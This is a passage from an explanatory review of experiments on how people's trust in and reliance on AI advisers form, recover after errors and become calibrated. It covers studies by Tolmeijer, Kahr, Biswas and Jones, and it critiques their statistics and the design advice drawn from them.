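Tolmeijer next compared trust in machine and human advisers. For *Capable but Amoral?* (2022), she, Christen and colleagues asked 428 people to play drone operators in a video-game simulation. Some had to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory and could land in only one place. Others had to shoot down a terrorist drone before it reached a football stadium, knowing that this might kill people nearby. Each decision had three options. For example, a rescue operator might have 30 seconds to choose between an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87 and a 48% chance of saving 92.

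Every participant made four decisions with an AI expert and four with a human expert. Both were characters in the game, and their advice was equally good. Half the time they recommended the option with the best odds, and half the time the one with the best expected outcome. For some participants the expert only gave advice, while for others the expert made the decision and the participant could veto it. This difference had no significant effect on trust or reliance.

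Participants trusted the AI slightly more overall (5.36 against 5.11). They rated it higher on capacity trust, which is confidence in an expert's ability (5.66 against 5.15), but lower on moral trust, which covers qualities such as sincerity and integrity (4.46 against 5.00).

The AI's overall lead may come from how the questionnaire worked. Participants could mark a quality as not applicable, and they did so about 121 times per item for the AI's moral qualities, compared with 45 for the human's. The scores leave out these answers, so the AI's overall score probably depends more on its capacity score. A plain average of the capacity and moral scores would be nearly the same for the AI (5.06) and the human (5.08).

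Reliance on both experts grew over the four decisions:

| Advice rejected | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Decision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert | 52% | 55% | 39% | 38% |
| Human expert | 50% | 49% | 46% | 43% |

The paper reports a significant difference between the experts in the third and fourth decisions (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001) but not in the first two. Its figures for the second decision are inconsistent, because a gap of six percentage points among 428 people should give a p-value of at most about 0.3 on the paired test the researchers used, not the reported 0.454. The difference between the experts is therefore less certain than the growth in reliance on both.

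Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that reliance grew because neither expert made a serious mistake. But participants could not check whether the advice was right, since people disagree about the right answer to such dilemmas. Someone who rejected the option with the best odds may have wanted to try to save more people.

The same paper claims that seeing an AI make mistakes early on can leave people with too little trust in it, which "unjustly lowers user reliance". It cites the house search experiment, which supports the claim only weakly. The drone experiment cannot test the claim. Neither expert gave clearly bad advice, so there were no early mistakes to compare with late ones. The drone task also had no right answers, so nobody can say that a given level of reliance was unjustly low.

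### Early and late errors

Patricia Kahr, then a doctoral researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, tested the timing of errors more directly. In Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), *The Trust Recovery Journey*, 208 people judged 14 legal cases, each time before and after advice from an algorithm. The advice was good overall but contained an occasional error, either early or late. Trust fell significantly after early and late errors but recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

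These results match the main finding of the house search that people can regain trust after an early failure if good advice follows. They also suggest that early errors reduce reliance more than later ones, which the 2021 paper did not test statistically. Kahr and colleagues think a good start makes people more tolerant of a later mistake. However, one significant drop and one non-significant drop are weak evidence of a difference, as with the group comparisons in the house search.

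Good advice seems to build trust as well as restore it. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), an earlier experiment by Kahr's group, participants estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with help from either a more accurate or a less accurate model. Those with the more accurate model trusted it more, and their trust rose over the session.

Other researchers found longer-lasting effects. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) describes two experiments in which an algorithm made a substantial error. An early error reduced reliance considerably and persistently, while a late one had a smaller, temporary effect. But timing made no difference when users had more control over how they used the predictions. This could help explain why order had such unclear effects in the house search, where people were free to ignore the advice, although the two studies used different tasks.

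Trust can also recover only partly. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes an experiment in which the quality of an AI's advice got worse and then improved. People trusted the AI less as its advice got worse, and their trust did not return to its original level when the advice improved.

All these experiments are short. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most studies of AI-assisted decisions take place in a single session and cannot show whether effects last. One exception, a delivery-planning experiment in Kahr's 2025 dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, had four sessions over two weeks. Kahr concludes from the dissertation's studies as a whole that some initial experiences can anchor people's behaviour,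 so that they temporarily rely on a system too much or too little. People also became more tolerant of errors as they got to know a system, which Kahr warns may not always be appropriate.

Kahr also interviewed logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. According to de Jong, they came to trust it despite knowing its faults, and their trust depended on its consistency and transparency as well as its performance. But interviews with current users may miss people who gave up on a tool early, who would be the most likely to have a lasting bad first impression.

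### How slowly beliefs change

People now use the same AI system for many kinds of work, and it may be better at some than at others. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how experience with one task affects expectations about the next. The 240 participants each did ten rounds of grammar checking, ten of travel planning and ten of answering questions about images. As in the house search, which Gadiraju had also worked on, the researchers scripted the AI's answers in advance, with a fixed accuracy for each task.

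In each round, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, and found out whether it was right. They then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future. The researchers could compare these estimates with the system's actual accuracy, which made calibration easier to study than in 2021.

Participants' estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. If one person's estimate at the end of a task was ten points higher than another's, their first estimate in the next task was three to four points higher on average. Someone whose estimate was 90% at the end of grammar checking would thus begin travel planning about 9 to 12 points above someone whose estimate was 60%, although skill at checking grammar is little evidence of knowing train times.

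Within each task, estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, which specifies how much new evidence should change a belief. To apply the rule, Biswas and colleagues treated each person's starting belief as if it came from a certain number of past cases.

Suppose someone believes that an AI is right 70% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen it answer ten questions and get seven right. They then see ten new answers, of which five are right. Together that makes 12 right answers out of 20, so their belief should fall to 60%:

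(10 × 0.70 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 0.60

At half the Bayesian rate, the person's estimate of the AI's accuracy falls only to about 65%. If the AI's true accuracy on this task is 50%, that is still 15 points too high. Someone who starts at 30% should believe 40% after the same ten answers but reaches only about 35%, which is 15 points too low, so a good first impression can mislead people as much as a bad one.

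The order of the ten answers does not affect this calculation. Slow updating gives extra weight to people's starting beliefs, but not to the first answers they see, so it is evidence of carry-over and does not by itself establish a first-impression effect. Starting beliefs also come from more than experience with the system, since people in this experiment who were generally more inclined to trust automation began with higher estimates.

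Few individual responses match the "half the rate" average. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change from one round to the next. The rest moved by about 95% of the Bayesian amount. In the example, some people might stay at 70% while others drop to around 60%. The more a result surprised people, the more likely they were to change their estimate.

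The 95% figure leaves out every case in which someone should have changed their estimate and didn't, so it does not show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn at all. Some people may also have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider.

### Learning without feedback

Participants in that experiment found out after every round whether the AI had been right, but users of real systems often don't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters in four experiments with real language models.

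Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, a mixed adviser in two, and an unhelpful adviser in none.

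In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's initial answer. The table shows how often people switched to the adviser's answer, depending on its record in the first four. Because the researchers knew the initial answers, they could tell when the advice changed someone's mind, which they couldn't do in the house search.

| Experiment | People | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
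|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, language model | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment is the best test of feedback because Jones and colleagues randomly decided who received it. With feedback, people followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.351), even though the helpful model had been right every time and the unhelpful one had been wrong all four times.

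Half of the experiment's 420 participants saw only a one-line hint giving the adviser's answer, without any conversation. They followed hints less often than the other half, but feedback affected both halves in the same way. With feedback, 25% followed a helpful source and 6% an unhelpful one, compared with 19% and 16% without it.

Reliance was high from the beginning and fell mainly when people saw evidence of errors. The fourth experiment used GPT-5 and had 386 participants, including those who played the human advisers. When people first disagreed with the model, 83% switched to its answer. After four helpful conversations, 90% did, which was not a significant rise. The first figure may be too high, since the model was right more often in the first conversation than in the last. When the researchers allowed for this by using only first conversations with the mixed adviser, reliance rose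 from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041). A good record may therefore have increased reliance, but most of the reliance was present before the model had a record.

This result conflicts less with the 2023 legal experiment than it seems to. In that experiment, reported trust rose with an accurate model, but people's reliance held steady, as it mostly did here.

### When trust can become calibrated

Together, these experiments suggest that experience calibrates trust only if people can tell whether the advice was right, either by checking it themselves, as in the house search, or by finding out the correct answer later.

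Partial knowledge helps people resist wrong advice on individual questions. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that a language model would persuade 82% of people who held a right answer with 50% confidence to abandon it, and 60% of those with 90% confidence. But resisting some wrong advice did not make people warier of the model. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, participants followed the unhelpful model less than the helpful one in the first conversations but followed both equally in the last, although they judged that the helpful model was wrong less often.

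Feedback also has limits, because a good record does not guarantee that the next answer is right. In the third experiment, the last question was always one the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The 67% who followed the helpful model gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Their trust was reasonable because the model had answered all four earlier questions correctly, but its reliability changed without warning. People face a similar risk when they move from a task an AI does well to one it does badly.

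A bad first impression can keep people from seeing the evidence that would correct it. Someone who stops opening a system's suggestions will not notice if they improve. The experiment on belief updating avoided this problem by showing all participants the AI's answer and whether it was right, even when they chose not to use it. Outside the laboratory, excessive trust may be easier to correct than excessive distrust when errors are obvious, but harder when they are hidden.

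### Testing Tolmeijer's design advice

Tolmeijer's papers recommend that systems behave consistently, visibly improve and give users realistic expectations. The later experiments support all three to some extent, but mostly as ways to gain trust. Whether following these recommendations also calibrates trust depends on the circumstances.

Kahr's experiments confirm that consistently good advice restores trust, but such advice can also make users less alert to the system's next error. Without feedback, people kept following a model that was consistently wrong. Consistency helps calibration most when the system is about equally reliable across the tasks people use it for, or when they can see where its reliability differs.

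When a system has improved, making the improvement visible is useful because people's beliefs otherwise lag behind. Telling users about an update may help them reconsider. It may have done so in the blurred-photograph experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, but that experiment had no comparison group that was not told about the update. The 2021 paper also suggests making a system appear to improve, but appearance alone does not help users calibrate their trust, and without feedback they cannot distinguish it from real improvement.

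The advice to set realistic expectations, from the 2022 paper by Tolmeijer and colleagues, has the strongest support. If people rely heavily on a language model from their first conversation, they need accurate information before they start. A general warning is probably too weak. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, but about 90% of those in the second experiment still adopted its answer in the last conversation. The warning may have had some effect, since there was no unwarned group for comparison, but participants still relied heavily on bad advice.

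More specific information might work better, such as how often a system is right on each kind of task. The carry-over between grammar checking and travel planning is a reason to give separate figures, since a single figure for the whole system would hide differences that users need to know about. None of these experiments tested separate figures for each kind of task.

No accuracy figure is possible for moral decisions, so Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest instead that when time is short, the AI should state which value guided its advice, such as saving as many people as possible on average. A drone operator who disagreed with that aim could then reject the advice, even though nobody could tell them whether it was correct.
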